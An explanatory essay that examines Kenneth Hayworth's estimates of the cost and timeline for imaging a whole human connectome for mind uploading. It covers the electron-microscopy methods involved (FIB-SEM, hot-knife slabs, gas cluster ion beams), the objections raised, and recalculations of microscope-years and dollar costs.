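# Kenneth Hayworth's 2012 estimate of the cost and time to map a whole human connectome

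## What Hayworth estimated, and why he thought a wiring map would be enough

A connectome is a map of every neuron in a nervous system and of every synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. In 2012 the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth published "Electron Imaging Technology for Whole Brain Neural Circuit Mapping", a paper on what it would take to image a human brain finely enough to make one. He wanted the map for mind uploading, the idea that a computer could one day run a model of a particular person's brain and so carry on that person's memories and personality. The paper appeared in a special issue of the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* on that subject.

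The account below relies on Hayworth's later statements and other people's reports of his views, not on the text of the 2012 paper. Most of the dates and cost figures come from sources from 2014 to 2018, and those in the paper may differ.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion synapses. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) use a volume of 1.2 million cubic millimetres for the human brain and 500 for the mouse brain in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*. When Hayworth wrote, biologists had finished only one connectome, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections.

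The brain's wiring is also hard to map because it is so fine. Neurons reach one another through long, tightly packed fibres, the thinnest less than 40 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Visible light has a wavelength at least ten times that, so an ordinary light microscope blurs neighbouring fibres together. Electron microscopy (EM), which uses electrons instead of light, shows both the fibres and the synapses, and in 2012 it was the only technique that could trace all the wiring in a piece of brain. Hayworth preferred a resolution of about ten nanometres in all three dimensions, fine enough to follow a thin fibre from one image to the next without losing it or joining it to the wrong cell.

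*The Strange Neuroscience of Immortality*, a profile in The Chronicle Review (Goldstein, 2012), described Hayworth as a veteran of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory who, as a graduate student, built a device in his garage that changed how researchers cut brain tissue for the electron microscope. He later worked at Harvard and then at Janelia, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's research campus. In 2010 he co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, which offered prizes to anyone who could preserve a whole brain with its connectome intact. He hoped to have his own brain preserved and, eventually, scanned.

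### Working down from cognition

The best-known plan for copying a brain is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It proposes that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole. They would need a database of all the relevant low-level facts, plus the local rules by which each part changes state from moment to moment. Running the rules on the database should reproduce the brain's behaviour, even if no one can say how the brain produces intelligence. Similarly, a software emulator can run an old program whose logic the emulator's author never studied.

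Hayworth attended that workshop and agreed with most of its conclusions, but not this one. He explained why in a 2014 interview, *Ken Hayworth on brain emulation prospects*, with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hayworth said that copying a brain without understanding it is technically possible, but he seriously doubted that anyone would succeed that way. He compared this to flight. The Wright brothers needed a theory of lift, drag and thrust, even though one can argue that heavier-than-air machines must be possible because birds exist, and that in the worst case an engineer could copy the flapping.

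This disagreement affects the cost of a scan. Knowing what the brain stores, and where, would let someone scan for that alone instead of recording every detail that might matter. For example, certain inhibitory neurons in the cortex limit how many of the main excitatory cells fire at once. Hayworth, being deliberately provocative, doubted that a future upload would model these inhibitory neurons in any detail, since a programmer could enforce the limit directly. He argued that by the time anyone can attempt a human upload, much simpler experiments will have settled which shortcuts are safe.

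His theory of what the brain stores began with ACT-R, a framework that the psychologist John Anderson developed for modelling how people think. An ACT-R model contains two kinds of knowledge. "Declarative chunks" are symbolic memories, such as the fact that three plus four is seven. "Productions" are if-then rules, such as "if the goal is to isolate x and the equation adds a number to x, then subtract that number from both sides." The model fires one rule at a time, and each takes 50 milliseconds. With practice, it adjusts the weights on its rules and memories and forms new ones. Researchers can compare its speed and mistakes with those of students learning algebra.

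If the mind does work roughly like this, a scan would have to recover a person's chunks, rules and weights. These are not physical objects, so Hayworth also had to explain how neurons could encode them. In a second 2012 paper he made a first attempt using autoassociative networks, which store a pattern in the strengths of the connections between units and can restore the whole pattern from a fragment. If the brain stores memories and rules this way, one person's knowledge differs from another's in which neurons connect and how strongly. EM shows the connections, and Hayworth said in a talk to other emulation researchers, Carboncopies' *Mapping Connectomes with Ion Beam SEM* (2018), that the fine structure of a synapse should make it possible to work out its strength too.

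Muehlhauser was not convinced that ACT-R could support this argument. He rarely saw anyone but its proponents mention it, and it seemed to be absent from both the roughly 1,100-page *Oxford Handbook of Cognitive Neuroscience* and the 1,800-page *Encyclopedia of Behavioral Neuroscience*. Hayworth conceded that neuroscientists rarely discussed ACT-R, but he blamed them for this, since most of those he had met had never heard of it. He said the theory belongs to cognitive science, where he counted 1,035 publications about it or using it. He thought neuroscience needed a theory of this kind, because explaining the mind from neurons alone would be like explaining Microsoft Word transistor by transistor.

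Muehlhauser then asked for a surprising prediction that had come true, and Hayworth gave two. In 2008 Anderson and colleagues used an ACT-R model to predict the level and timing of activity in brain scans as well as people's behaviour, although ACT-R's developers had worked for years without such data. ACT-R had also separated knowledge of facts from knowledge of procedures from the start, a division that studies of amnesia later made standard, while the rival system Soar had treated all knowledge as procedural and lost favour. But Hayworth said that novel predictions were the wrong test, because ACT-R is a summary of what cognitive science has found, and its developers revise it when it fails.

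That is a fair defence of ACT-R as a research tool, but it gives much less support to the claim that a wiring map would be enough. A count of publications shows that people use a theory. ACT-R's developers keep adjusting it to fit the evidence, so it cannot lend much independent support to a claim about synapses, which it does not describe anyway. Hayworth's argument from ACT-R to a wiring map also depends on the link between cognitive models and neural networks, which he himself said was among the weakest in the whole chain of explanation from consciousness down to cells.

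Hayworth's scanning requirement does not depend on ACT-R, because any theory that places long-term memory in the pattern and strength of synapses would give the same requirement. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Quest to Upload Your Mind Into the Digital Space*, the conventional wisdom among neuroscientists is that the brain's anatomical structure contains the mind and its memories, though this is still a hypothesis.

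### Is the wiring enough?

Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist at Duke University, made the bluntest objection, telling Smithsonian magazine that the brain "is not computable". Emulation assumes that it is. Sandberg and Bostrom derive this assumption from the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a general-purpose computer can compute any function that a physical system computes. If brain activity is such a function, a computer with enough time and memory can reproduce it. The magazine printed no argument for Nicolelis's claim, so it is hard to assess. If he is right, uploading would fail however good the scan, but the map would cost the same and still be useful to biologists.

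In *My Brain, my Mind, and I*, published in the same journal issue as Hayworth's paper, Hauskeller (2012) raised a philosophical objection. He saw little reason to suppose that an exact functional copy of a brain would have similar experiences, and even less to think that it would be the same self. Hayworth's answer, in Mindful's *Would You Upload Your Brain to the Cloud?*, was that C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, would still be C-3PO if its hard drive were moved to a new body, and that a second robot with a copy of the drive would be C-3PO too. He said the same must be true of people if, as materialists believe, the mind is the brain. This will persuade those who already hold that view, but it assumes that copying a brain's function also copies its experience, which is what Hauskeller doubted.

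A direct objection to the estimate is that a wiring map leaves out molecules that affect how neurons behave. A neuron's response to a signal depends on its ion channels, the protein pores that let charged atoms through its membrane, and on the receptors at its synapses. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) point out in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey for which they consulted Hayworth and many other experts, that EM captures very little of this molecular detail. Two brains with identical wiring could in principle behave differently because their channels differ. If so, a scan of the wiring alone would miss some of the information an upload needs, and Hayworth's estimate would not include the cost of collecting it.

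At the 2018 talk, a questioner asked whether the ion beam that strips away the tissue could also collect molecular information. In Carboncopies, Hayworth replied that the structural connectome is probably sufficient by itself, because high-resolution images contain so many features that correlate with molecular ones that a model should be able to infer the rest. If that fails, he said, the missing information will almost certainly be the density of ion channels on particular classes of neurons. Researchers could then stain the brain, before scanning it, with tags that bind to those channels and are visible under the electron microscope.

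The first part is an empirical assumption, and it remains open. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is still unknown how to infer function from structure, or which biological details a faithful emulation needs. The roundworm is the usual test case because its wiring has been public for decades. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital models of small nervous systems, argues that a wiring diagram alone cannot contain enough information, because nobody has managed to emulate the worm. That conclusion is a little hasty, since the failure might also reflect poor modelling, and Hayworth was relying on detailed images of synapses, which hold more information than a list of which cells connect. Zanichelli and colleagues also report partial successes, in which worm models constrained by the connectome reproduce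 specific behaviours. The neuroscientist Ila Fiete, also quoted by the McGovern Institute, sees promise in studies that combine a connectome with machine learning and existing knowledge of a circuit to infer what single neurons do. She is more worried about whole brains, because no one knows what most of their circuits are for.

The second part of the reply is safer, but by adding protein tags it concedes that a wiring map alone may not be enough. A whole human brain would also have to take up the tags evenly, and the list of tags would have to be right before the scan starts. Ion-beam imaging destroys the tissue as it goes, as Hayworth told the same audience, so nobody could return to a scanned brain for a protein that turned out to matter. This is one more reason for him to insist, against Sandberg and Bostrom, that understanding will come first.

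It also explains his interest in preservation. The method he favoured, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, uses the fixative glutaraldehyde to lock proteins in place, adds an antifreeze and stores the brain at −135°C before any staining. Someone a century from now could warm the brain and apply whatever stain the science of the day called for. Costandi (2026), in *Afterlife*, reports a survey of more than 300 American doctors whose median estimate was a 25.5% chance that preservation under the right conditions keeps enough neural information for future revival. Few doctors study how synapses store memories, though, so the survey is better evidence that doctors take the idea seriously than that it is correct.

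### The dates and the price

Hayworth's long-range forecast changed little in six years. In 2012 he told The Chronicle Review that mind uploading would be as common as laser eye surgery by 2110. In 2018 he told Mindful that the first successful upload was at least 50 years away and that routine uploading was 100 years away, which would be 2118.

In 2014 Muehlhauser asked Hayworth which projects could show real progress within ten years, and Hayworth proposed a "connectome observatory" for the mouse. One team would learn to preserve and stain an entire mouse brain and cut it into cubes about 50 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide, without losing tissue at the cuts. Another would build hundreds of cheap focused ion beam scanning electron microscopes (FIB-SEMs), which shave a few nanometres off a block with an ion beam, image the fresh surface and repeat. Existing models cost more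 than a million dollars each, but Hayworth thought engineers could simplify them for mass production. Researchers would then load whichever cubes they needed to follow a circuit from one region of the brain to another. Hayworth thought this was feasible in ten years, with funding. The observatory would have traced chosen circuits across one mouse brain, without producing a complete mouse connectome. He was more pessimistic about human brain emulation than his reputation suggests, and called it "ludicrous" to expect significant progress within a decade or two.

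According to Smithsonian magazine, in an article that Air & Space also ran, scanning a human brain in ten-nanometre cubes with the technology of the day would take "a million electron microscopes running in parallel for ten years". This is the most quoted number from the period, but it is probably not safe to attribute it to Hayworth. The article puts the phrase in quotation marks without naming a speaker. Hayworth is the obvious candidate, because the passage is about the scale he thought necessary, but it could equally have come from someone else. The undated article gives Hayworth's age as 43. He was 41 in the spring of 2012, which suggests it was published in 2014 or 2015.

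His fullest timetable is the one in the Carboncopies talk, and he called it speculative. He expected a convincing demonstration of memory decoding, meaning that someone reads a stored memory out of a small connectome, early in the 2020s. The imaging of a whole mouse connectome would follow, at a date he did not give. He put the upload of a mouse about 20 years away and the imaging of the first human connectome about 30. The first human upload would not come before the middle of the century, and ordinary people would not be able to afford one until late in it. Then he added that all this might be too optimistic by a factor of two or three, which is a large allowance. Applied to the waiting times from 2018, it gives these dates:

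| Milestone | As stated in 2018 | Wait twice as long | Wait three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload of a mouse | about 2038 | about 2058 | about 2078 |
| First human connectome imaged | about 2048 | about 2078 | about 2108 |
| First human upload | not before about 2050 | not before about 2080 | not before about 2115 |

So the talk is consistent with a human connectome in the late 2040s or in the twenty-second century. Hayworth himself said that uploading might not be available until the next century. He was also arguing for brain preservation, and the further off uploading is, the more people would need preservation to reach it. He thought the technique was simple enough for any hospital, but would not recommend it for people until researchers had published the procedures and the medical community had reviewed them.

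Hayworth said the first human upload would cost "tens of billions of dollars" and be a project on the scale of the Apollo programme. Later in the talk he gave a figure of $10 billion, based on a plant resembling a modern semiconductor factory, where several thousand electron microscopes, each scanning with dozens of beams at once, would run for several years. He called this an estimate for the first human upload too, but he had described only the scanning. The $10 billion probably covers the images and the larger sum the whole project, including the neuroscience needed to use them, though he never divided the cost that way.

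Both sums are estimates for equipment that nobody could have bought in 2018. Hayworth told his audience that no existing technique could image even a whole mouse brain. The plant he was pricing depended on a new way of stripping tissue with a broad ion beam, which he had only just begun to get working on a small test rig.

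## How the proposed imaging method works

The broad ion beam was the newest part of a method that Hayworth and his colleagues had been developing for years. They fix the brain with chemicals, stain it, embed it in plastic and cut the plastic block into slabs. A microscope images each slab while an ion beam strips it away a few nanometres at a time, and software joins the images into one volume. Researchers have used these steps to image a fly's whole central nervous system with FIB-SEM, which uses a narrow ion beam. Hayworth hoped that a broad beam would make the method fast enough for much larger brains.

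### Fixing, staining and embedding

An electron microscope works in a vacuum, where fresh tissue would dry out, and unstained tissue shows very little contrast. Chemical preparation solves both problems. Hayworth, Xu and colleagues (2015) describe how they prepared mouse cortex in *Ultrastructurally-smooth thick partitioning and volume stitching for larger-scale connectomics*. They pumped two fixatives, glutaraldehyde and paraformaldehyde, through the blood vessels of an anaesthetised mouse, then removed the brain, sliced it and soaked the slices in compounds of osmium and uranium. According to Janelia, osmium binds mainly to cell membranes. Its heavy atoms scatter electrons strongly, so cell outlines stand out. Finally, the team replaced the tissue's water with alcohol, added liquid resin and let the resin harden for a day at 65°C.

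The resin holds the tissue's fine structure in place while a knife cuts through it. The team had considered cutting the tissue into slabs before embedding it, but this did unacceptable damage to the cut surfaces. To keep the cuts from breaking the wiring, the whole brain must therefore be embedded in resin before it is cut, which is easy with a fly brain but very hard with a human one.

### Why depth resolution matters

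The usual way to image tissue in three dimensions is to cut it into sections 30 to 40 nanometres thick, photograph each one and stack the pictures. Each picture can show details of about 4 nanometres across the section, but merges everything within the section's thickness. A very thin fibre that runs down through the sections appears as a small dot in each picture and is fairly easy to follow. If the fibre turns sideways, it can lie entirely inside one section, where it blurs into the structures around it.

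In *Enhanced FIB-SEM systems for large-volume 3D imaging*, Xu, Hayworth and colleagues (2017) used FIB-SEM to image part of the fly's visual system in 10-nanometre voxels (the small cubes that make up a three-dimensional image). They compared the result with an earlier study of equivalent tissue in sections 40 nanometres thick. In one column of cells, the finer images revealed 50% more synaptic connections. Reconstructing the neurons was three to five times faster. The studies used different kinds of microscope, so depth resolution may not explain the whole difference.

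Cutting thinner sections is not a good solution. Xu and colleagues say that diamond knives become inconsistent at steps below 20 nanometres. Thinner sections are also more fragile, and there are more of them to lose. Hayworth told the Carboncopies audience that a mouse brain would need hundreds of thousands of ultrathin sections and a human brain millions, and he did not believe anyone could credibly scale the technique up to either. The piece of human cortex in Google Research's *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex* took about 5,300 sections, each 30 nanometres thick, for a total depth of only 0.16 millimetres.

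Resolution has become a weaker argument for using an ion beam since then. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024), Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues reconstructed a complete fly brain from 40-nanometre sections, and they say that advances in software have closed the gap with FIB-SEM. Mammals have thicker fibres than flies, so such sections may well be good enough for a human brain too. Xu and colleagues themselves thought that 16-nanometre voxels should be enough to trace circuits in a mouse. The stronger reason to use an ion beam is now the difficulty of cutting and collecting millions of fragile sections, which better software does not reduce.

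### The focused ion beam

FIB-SEM images the surface of a solid block, so it needs no ultrathin sections. The electron beam's energy is so low that only the top few nanometres contribute to each image. A beam of gallium ions then removes that layer, which Hayworth and colleagues compare to sandblasting. The ion beam can be a hundred times wider than the layer it removes, as long as its position stays steady, whereas a knife's edge has to be finer than the section it cuts. The voxels are typically 5 to 10 nanometres wide in every direction, and Janelia has gone down to 4.

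Because the ion beam destroys the tissue, any mistake is permanent. Xu and colleagues warn that if the beam goes out of control, it can remove up to a micrometre of unimaged tissue, which could waste months of work. Interruptions are common because the focus drifts within a day or two and the gallium source needs reheating every few days.

The team's machine pauses as soon as something goes wrong and later resumes where it stopped. It refocuses itself every few hours, and it adjusts the height of the ion beam by measuring how much of the beam misses the sample. The team ran it for 100 days on a fly's optic lobe, the part of the brain that handles vision, and imaged a block of about 180 by 100 by 50 micrometres. The run had more than 20 planned stops and several breakdowns, including a complete pump failure, but these interruptions left only one noticeable flaw in the final images.

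Even with better engineering, the sample can be only about as wide as a human hair. The ion beam has to hit the surface at a glancing angle to polish it smoothly, and if it travels too far across the block, it leaves streaks and waves. The Janelia researchers have given different limits. In 2015 Hayworth and colleagues found the damage unacceptable beyond about 100 micrometres. Xu and colleagues wrote that it appears at between 60 and 100 micrometres, and Hayworth said in his 2018 talk that samples generally have to be less than 50 micrometres wide.

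### Hot-knife sectioning

Hayworth's way around this limit was to cut a large block into slabs about 20 micrometres thick and image each one separately. Each slab is at least 500 times thicker than an ultrathin section, so it is much easier to handle. Hard resin crumbles when cut that thickly, but microscopists had found in the 1960s that heating the surface softens the resin enough to prevent this. They used metal blades, which probably damaged the cut faces.

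Hayworth and colleagues instead cut the slabs with a diamond knife at about 60°C. They used oil because water, the usual lubricant, did not work, and they vibrated the blade at ultrasonic frequency to stop it from sticking. After cutting, they flattened each slab on a hot plate, embedded it in fresh resin and mounted it with its thinnest side along the path of the ion beam. The cut faces were smooth but slightly wavy, so software had to flatten them in the images before lining up the two sides of a cut, using 100 to 200 matching points picked by hand.

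They tested how well fibres could be followed from one slab to the next. In mouse cortex, they traced 200 densely packed fibres across a cut and reported no failures. In a fly brain, where the fibres are thinner, two people independently tried to trace 406 fibres. One or both of them found 8 too ambiguous to follow, which gives a success rate of 98%. To estimate how much tissue the knife had destroyed, the team removed layers of different thicknesses from intact parts of the fly images and looked for the gap that caused the same mismatch as the real cut. They estimated that the cut had destroyed about 30 nanometres of tissue, or 0.15% of a slab.

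A 98% success rate is less impressive for a large brain, because a long fibre crosses many cuts. A fibre that runs straight through the slabs for one centimetre would cross 500 of them. If each cut had an independent 2% chance of breaking the trace, the chance of following the fibre all the way would be about 1 in 25,000. An even chance would require a failure rate of about 1 in 700 per cut. The real odds are probably better, since the thinnest fibres are likely to cause most of the failures and long-distance fibres in mammals tend to be thicker. But 200 mouse fibres are too few to show that the failure rate is low enough.

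Cutting the brain into slabs also lets several microscopes work on it at once. Xu and colleagues imaged nine neighbouring slabs from the centre of a fly's brain on two machines. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* describes a much larger project, in which seven FIB-SEMs took a year to image the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, cut into 66 slabs. This is the best evidence so far that the cuts do not prevent a complete map, at least in a brain smaller than a cubic millimetre. Hayworth and colleagues also showed that they could cut slabs again, crosswise, into pillars 20 micrometres wide, so in principle FIB-SEM can image a brain of any size.

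### From a narrow beam to a broad one

FIB-SEM is too slow for a large brain. The microscope scans one point at a time with a single electron beam, and a stronger beam produces a blurrier image, partly because electrons repel one another. A multibeam SEM avoids this limit by scanning with many beams side by side. The Zeiss models Hayworth had in mind have 61 or 91 beams, which together cover an area more than 200 micrometres across. A focused ion beam cannot clear even one area of that size, and it removes tissue far too slowly to keep up with the microscope.

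In 2018 Hayworth proposed changing how the tissue is removed. A robot would place each 20-micrometre slab on a silicon wafer, a disc used in chipmaking. A broad ion beam, aimed from above, would take 10 nanometres off the whole surface at once. The wafer would go to a multibeam SEM for imaging and then back to the ion beam, up to 2,000 times, until the slab was gone.

Hayworth said that a human brain would make about 5,000 slabs, each on its own wafer. This is probably too low, because he wanted to cut the brain from front to back, a length of roughly 17 centimetres, and 5,000 slabs of 20 micrometres add up to only 10 centimetres. The number would be closer to 8,500. The microscopes would have almost the same amount of work, since the volume of tissue doesn't change, but the robots would have more wafers to carry.

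His group's main version is gas cluster ion beam scanning electron microscopy (GCIB-SEM). According to Janelia's *Gas Cluster Ion Beam Scanning Electron Microscopy*, the beam is made of electrically charged clusters of about 2,000 argon atoms. Each cluster's energy is spread over all its atoms, so the atoms hit the surface much more gently than single ions would. The beam arrives at a glancing angle of 30 degrees and is broad enough to mill a whole wafer at once.

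Hayworth showed the first results in his 2018 talk, a volume spanning three one-micrometre-thick sections at a resolution better than 10 nanometres in all directions. Janelia describes a test on fly brain, probably the same one, with voxels of 6 by 6 by 4 nanometres. These results show that the broad beam can produce images about as fine as those from FIB-SEM. However, the prototype used a single-beam microscope, so it did not test the speed that the new design was meant to achieve.

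The sections were also 20 times thinner than the slabs in Hayworth's plan. Janelia gives a thickness range of 100 nanometres to one micrometre for GCIB-SEM sections. A human brain would need about 170,000 one-micrometre sections instead of 8,500 slabs, which is still far fewer than the millions that ultrathin cutting would require. However, every fibre would have to survive 20 times as many cuts as in the 2018 plan.

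In *Cluster-based milling method for large-field-of-view volume electron microscopy*, a 2023 doctoral thesis at LMU Munich, Kormacheva found that gas cluster milling can keep up with a multibeam SEM while maintaining adequate image quality. Milling speed matters because the microscopes are the expensive part and should not stand idle while the ion beam works. Kormacheva also built a device that irradiates the sections with electrons to make them conduct electricity. Without this or a similar treatment, charge from the microscope's beams can build up in the resin and distort the image.

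In *BIB-mSTEM Approach for Large Scale Acquisition of Brain Tissue* (2024), Kormacheva, Kievits and colleagues presented a related design that pairs a broad ion beam with a multibeam scanning transmission microscope. Collins and colleagues call it a promising direction and say it would use sections between 100 nanometres and 10 micrometres thick. The thickest of these would be half as thick as Hayworth's slabs.

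### What a human brain would add

Staining is probably the biggest unsolved problem. The 2015 tests used slices of mouse cortex only 100 micrometres thick, and Kormacheva developed a staining procedure for 500-micrometre slices. Collins and colleagues report that newer methods can stain a whole mouse brain consistently. But a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, which makes it about 13 times as wide. Diffusion time grows with the square of the distance, so a stain would take roughly 180 times as long to reach the middle. If it needed one week to soak through a mouse brain, it would need more than three years for a human one.

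Hayworth's preferred alternative is to pump the chemicals through the blood vessels, which reach every part of the brain. He said in the 2018 talk that a preserved brain, once warmed up, would be in an ideal state for this. The idea is reasonable because fixatives already enter the brain that way. But his example, a preserved rabbit brain, does not show that the method works for stains, because his team sliced the brain before preparing the tissue for the microscope.

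Strong staining also makes the tissue harder to cut. Many connectomics projects use a procedure that loads the tissue with extra osmium, and Hayworth and colleagues found that blocks treated this way tend to crack under the hot knife, which they called a significant limitation. One possible solution is to stain the brain lightly, cut it, and then add more stain to each slab. In their tests, this increased the contrast through the full 20-micrometre thickness of a lightly stained slab, but they were unsure whether it would help tissue that was already well stained. If this works, the heaviest staining would no longer have to reach the centre of an intact brain, though the fixative and resin still would.

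The blocks in the 2015 tests had faces about 1.5 by 3 millimetres, while a slab from the middle of a human brain would be around 14 centimetres wide. At the 2015 rate of a tenth of a millimetre per second, one knife could cut 8,500 such slabs in about five months, so speed is not the difficulty. But nobody has shown that a heated diamond blade several centimetres long, or a row of shorter ones, can make such a cut without cracking the resin or tearing the tissue. Cutting the brain into smaller blocks first would avoid the long blade, but the fibres would then cross more cuts.

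The ion beam would then have to remove tissue very evenly across the whole slab. If it removed 1% more at one edge than at the other, the difference after 20 micrometres would be 200 nanometres, or 20 image layers. Software could correct for a smooth slope, but irregular pits would be harder to correct, and tissue lost before imaging could not be recovered.

Kormacheva calculated that imaging a whole mouse brain with gas cluster milling is feasible, but that this depends heavily on how fast the microscopes are and how many run in parallel.

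## How many microscopes, how many years, how much money

A scanning project can trade microscopes for years, since 3,000 machines running for one year do the same work as 1,000 running for three. A convenient unit for comparing estimates is therefore the microscope-year, the work of one microscope running for one year. The formula is:

microscope-years = brain volume ÷ (voxel volume × voxels imaged per second × seconds in a year)

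A cubic millimetre holds 10¹⁵ voxels measuring ten nanometres on each side, so a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres holds about 1.2 × 10²¹. A microscope that images a million voxels per second would need about 38 million years to image one brain, and one a thousand times faster would need about 38,000 years.

### The speeds behind the estimates

The formula also gives the imaging speed implied by any estimate of machines and years. Smithsonian magazine's figure of a million microscopes for ten years comes to 10 million microscope-years, which implies about 4 million voxels per second for each machine. In *From the synaptome to the connectome* (2025), Nowinski quotes a comparable estimate from earlier work of 17 million years to image a human brain with a protocol used on a fly's. If that means a single microscope, it implies about 2 million ten-nanometre voxels per second.

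Hayworth's 2018 plan for a broad ion beam and multibeam SEMs assumes far higher imaging speeds. It calls for several thousand microscopes running for several years. If that means 3,000 microscopes for three years, each must image about 4.2 billion voxels per second. Hayworth said in the Carboncopies talk that a single microscope could image a mouse brain in about a year. For a brain of 450 cubic millimetres, the figure he uses, that requires about 14 billion voxels per second.

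The two speeds differ more than threefold. At the faster speed, a human brain would take only about 2,700 microscope-years, or 900 machines for three years. These were round numbers in a talk, and "several" is vague, so the mismatch is not a serious error, but it shows that the estimate is rough even on its own assumptions.

No microscope has sustained either speed. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a 91-beam SEM peaks at about 3.6 billion voxels per second but averages only 100 to 200 million once downtime and sample changes are included. To match Hayworth's figure for the human brain, a 91-beam machine would have to run at roughly its peak speed day and night for years. His figure for the mouse is four times that peak, which would take about 360 beams. He mentioned that Zeiss was working on microscopes with hundreds of beams, so he may have had one of those in mind.

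At the average speeds, imaging a human brain would take between 190,000 and 380,000 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues also cite an estimate of 30,000 electron microscopes running for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years, which is near the middle of this range. For a mouse brain, they calculate about 80 microscope-years, compared with the one Hayworth expected.

### Measured speeds

Collins and colleagues compare three EM systems that other groups have built. One is the multibeam SEM that Shapson-Coe and colleagues used to image the cubic millimetre of human cortex that Google helped to reconstruct. It had 61 beams, cost about $4 million and took 326 days, or about 70 million voxels per second. Each voxel measured 4 by 4 by 33 nanometres, about half the volume of a ten-nanometre cube, so the microscope imaged tissue about half as fast as it would have with ten-nanometre voxels at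 the same rate.

The other two systems use transmission electron microscopes, which send electrons through a very thin section and photograph a whole area at once. Yin and colleagues (2020) bought six second-hand ones, automated them and imaged a cubic millimetre of brain in six months. Zheng and colleagues (2024) saved time by steering the electron beam across nine neighbouring areas before moving the sample, though the speed they give is a projection.

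The table converts every estimate to microscope-years for one human brain, and gives the speed in ten-nanometre voxels so that the rows are comparable.

| Estimate | Microscope-years | Voxels per second |
|---|---|---|
| Smithsonian magazine, a million microscopes for ten years | 10 million | 4 million |
| Yin and colleagues' microscopes | 3.6 million | 11 million |
| Multibeam SEM used on the human cortex sample | 1.05 million | 36 million |
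| Zheng and colleagues' microscopes, projected | 333,000 | 114 million |
| 91-beam SEM at its average speed | 190,000 to 380,000 | 100 to 200 million |
| Hayworth, 3,000 multibeam SEMs for three years | 9,000 | 4.2 billion |
| Hayworth, scaled up from one mouse brain a year | 2,700 | 14 billion |

Voxel size explains some of this range. Doubling the width of a voxel cuts the number of voxels by a factor of eight. Xu and colleagues thought 16 nanometres was enough for a mouse, and going from 10 to 16 cuts the number by a factor of about four. The number of beams also matters, but the largest difference is between what microscopes have done and what Hayworth expected them to do.

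His plan requires each machine to process tissue more than 100 times as fast as the one that imaged the human cortex sample. Ten-nanometre voxels would increase the speed by a factor of about 1.9, and using 91 beams instead of 61 would increase it by a further factor of 1.5. The remaining factor of about 40 has to come from adding more beams or using the existing ones more of the time.

If swapping one wafer for another took half an hour, a microscope would lose only about a tenth of its time to changing samples. An average slice across a human brain has an area of about 70 square centimetres, so at the speed Hayworth needed, imaging each ten-nanometre layer would take nearly five hours.

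Moving the wafer between images is probably a bigger problem. A multibeam SEM covers a 200-micrometre square before the wafer has to move. At ten-nanometre resolution, that square contains 400 million pixels, which a 91-beam machine running at its peak would image in about a tenth of a second. If the move then took a second, the beams would be idle for 90% of the time. Hayworth's speeds therefore depend on very fast stages or much wider fields of view, as well as on more beams.

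### What $10 billion would buy

Hayworth's $10 billion would buy different amounts of imaging depending on the microscope. These figures use the prices and speeds in Collins and colleagues:

| Microscope | Price each | Number for $10 billion | Years to image a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues' | $250,000 | 40,000 | 90 |
| 61-beam SEM | $4 million | 2,500 | 420 |
| Zheng and colleagues', projected | $500,000 | 20,000 | 17 |

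The multibeam SEM, the type Hayworth was counting on, is the slowest for its price. It is more than three times as fast as one of Yin and colleagues' microscopes but costs 16 times as much.

The 17-year figure is optimistic because it seems to assume that the microscopes run almost constantly. Zheng and colleagues estimated that four microscopes, working 65% of the time, could image a cubic millimetre in 37 days. At that rate, 20,000 would take about 24 years to image a human brain. Both transmission systems are conversions of an old commercial model, and nobody could find 20,000 second-hand ones. Collins and colleagues suggest that mass production might keep down the price of new ones.

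These cheaper microscopes would also require the ultrathin sections that Hayworth designed his method to avoid, nearly four million of them, each 45 nanometres thick. Collins and colleagues calculate that 200 automated cutting machines could section a human brain in about 11 years, assuming minimal section loss and damage.

At $4 million each, the 2,500 multibeam SEMs in Hayworth's own plan would use up the whole $10 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues put the price of an advanced instrument at $0.5 million to $10 million and say that three to five years of maintenance costs about as much as the instrument itself. That would bring the total to roughly $20 billion, not including staff, a building, or staining and cutting the brain.

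The ion-beam machines would also cost extra, and the plant would need enough of them to keep up with the microscopes. With 8,500 slabs and 2,000 layers in each, the plant would have to complete 17 million milling steps, or one every 5.6 seconds for three years. If each step took an hour, including loading, the plant would need about 650 ion-beam machines running constantly, plus spares for breakdowns.

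Zanichelli and colleagues also put the cost of running an advanced microscope at $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, depending on how much it is used. Even at $1,000, Hayworth's 9,000 microscope-years would cost about $79 billion, and 300,000 microscope-years would cost $2.6 trillion. A factory with thousands of identical machines should run them more cheaply than a laboratory with one or two. Still, judging by these rates, the purchase price of the microscopes is a poor guide to the total cost.

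In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons estimates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, ten times Hayworth's figure. Later ones would cost tens of billions each, because the first project has to buy the microscopes. Schons, who also worked on the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, multiplies a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars for a mouse connectome by 1,000. The estimate uses current prices for microscopes and storage, assumes that software will take over nearly all the proofreading, and allows for methods other than EM.

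A multiplier of 1,000 is a little low. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but 2,400 times the volume, and the work of imaging grows with volume. But prices may fall. The same essay gives an optimistic guess of tens of billions of dollars for a complete human brain emulation by the late 2040s, less than it estimates the connectome alone would cost today. Schons says that the true cost could easily be ten times higher and that the work could take 20 to 50 years longer.

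### Storing the images

Collins and colleagues calculate that images of a human brain in 18-nanometre voxels, at one byte per voxel, would fill about 206 exabytes (206 million terabytes). Hard disks cost about $11 per terabyte in 2023, so the storage would have cost nearly $2.3 billion.

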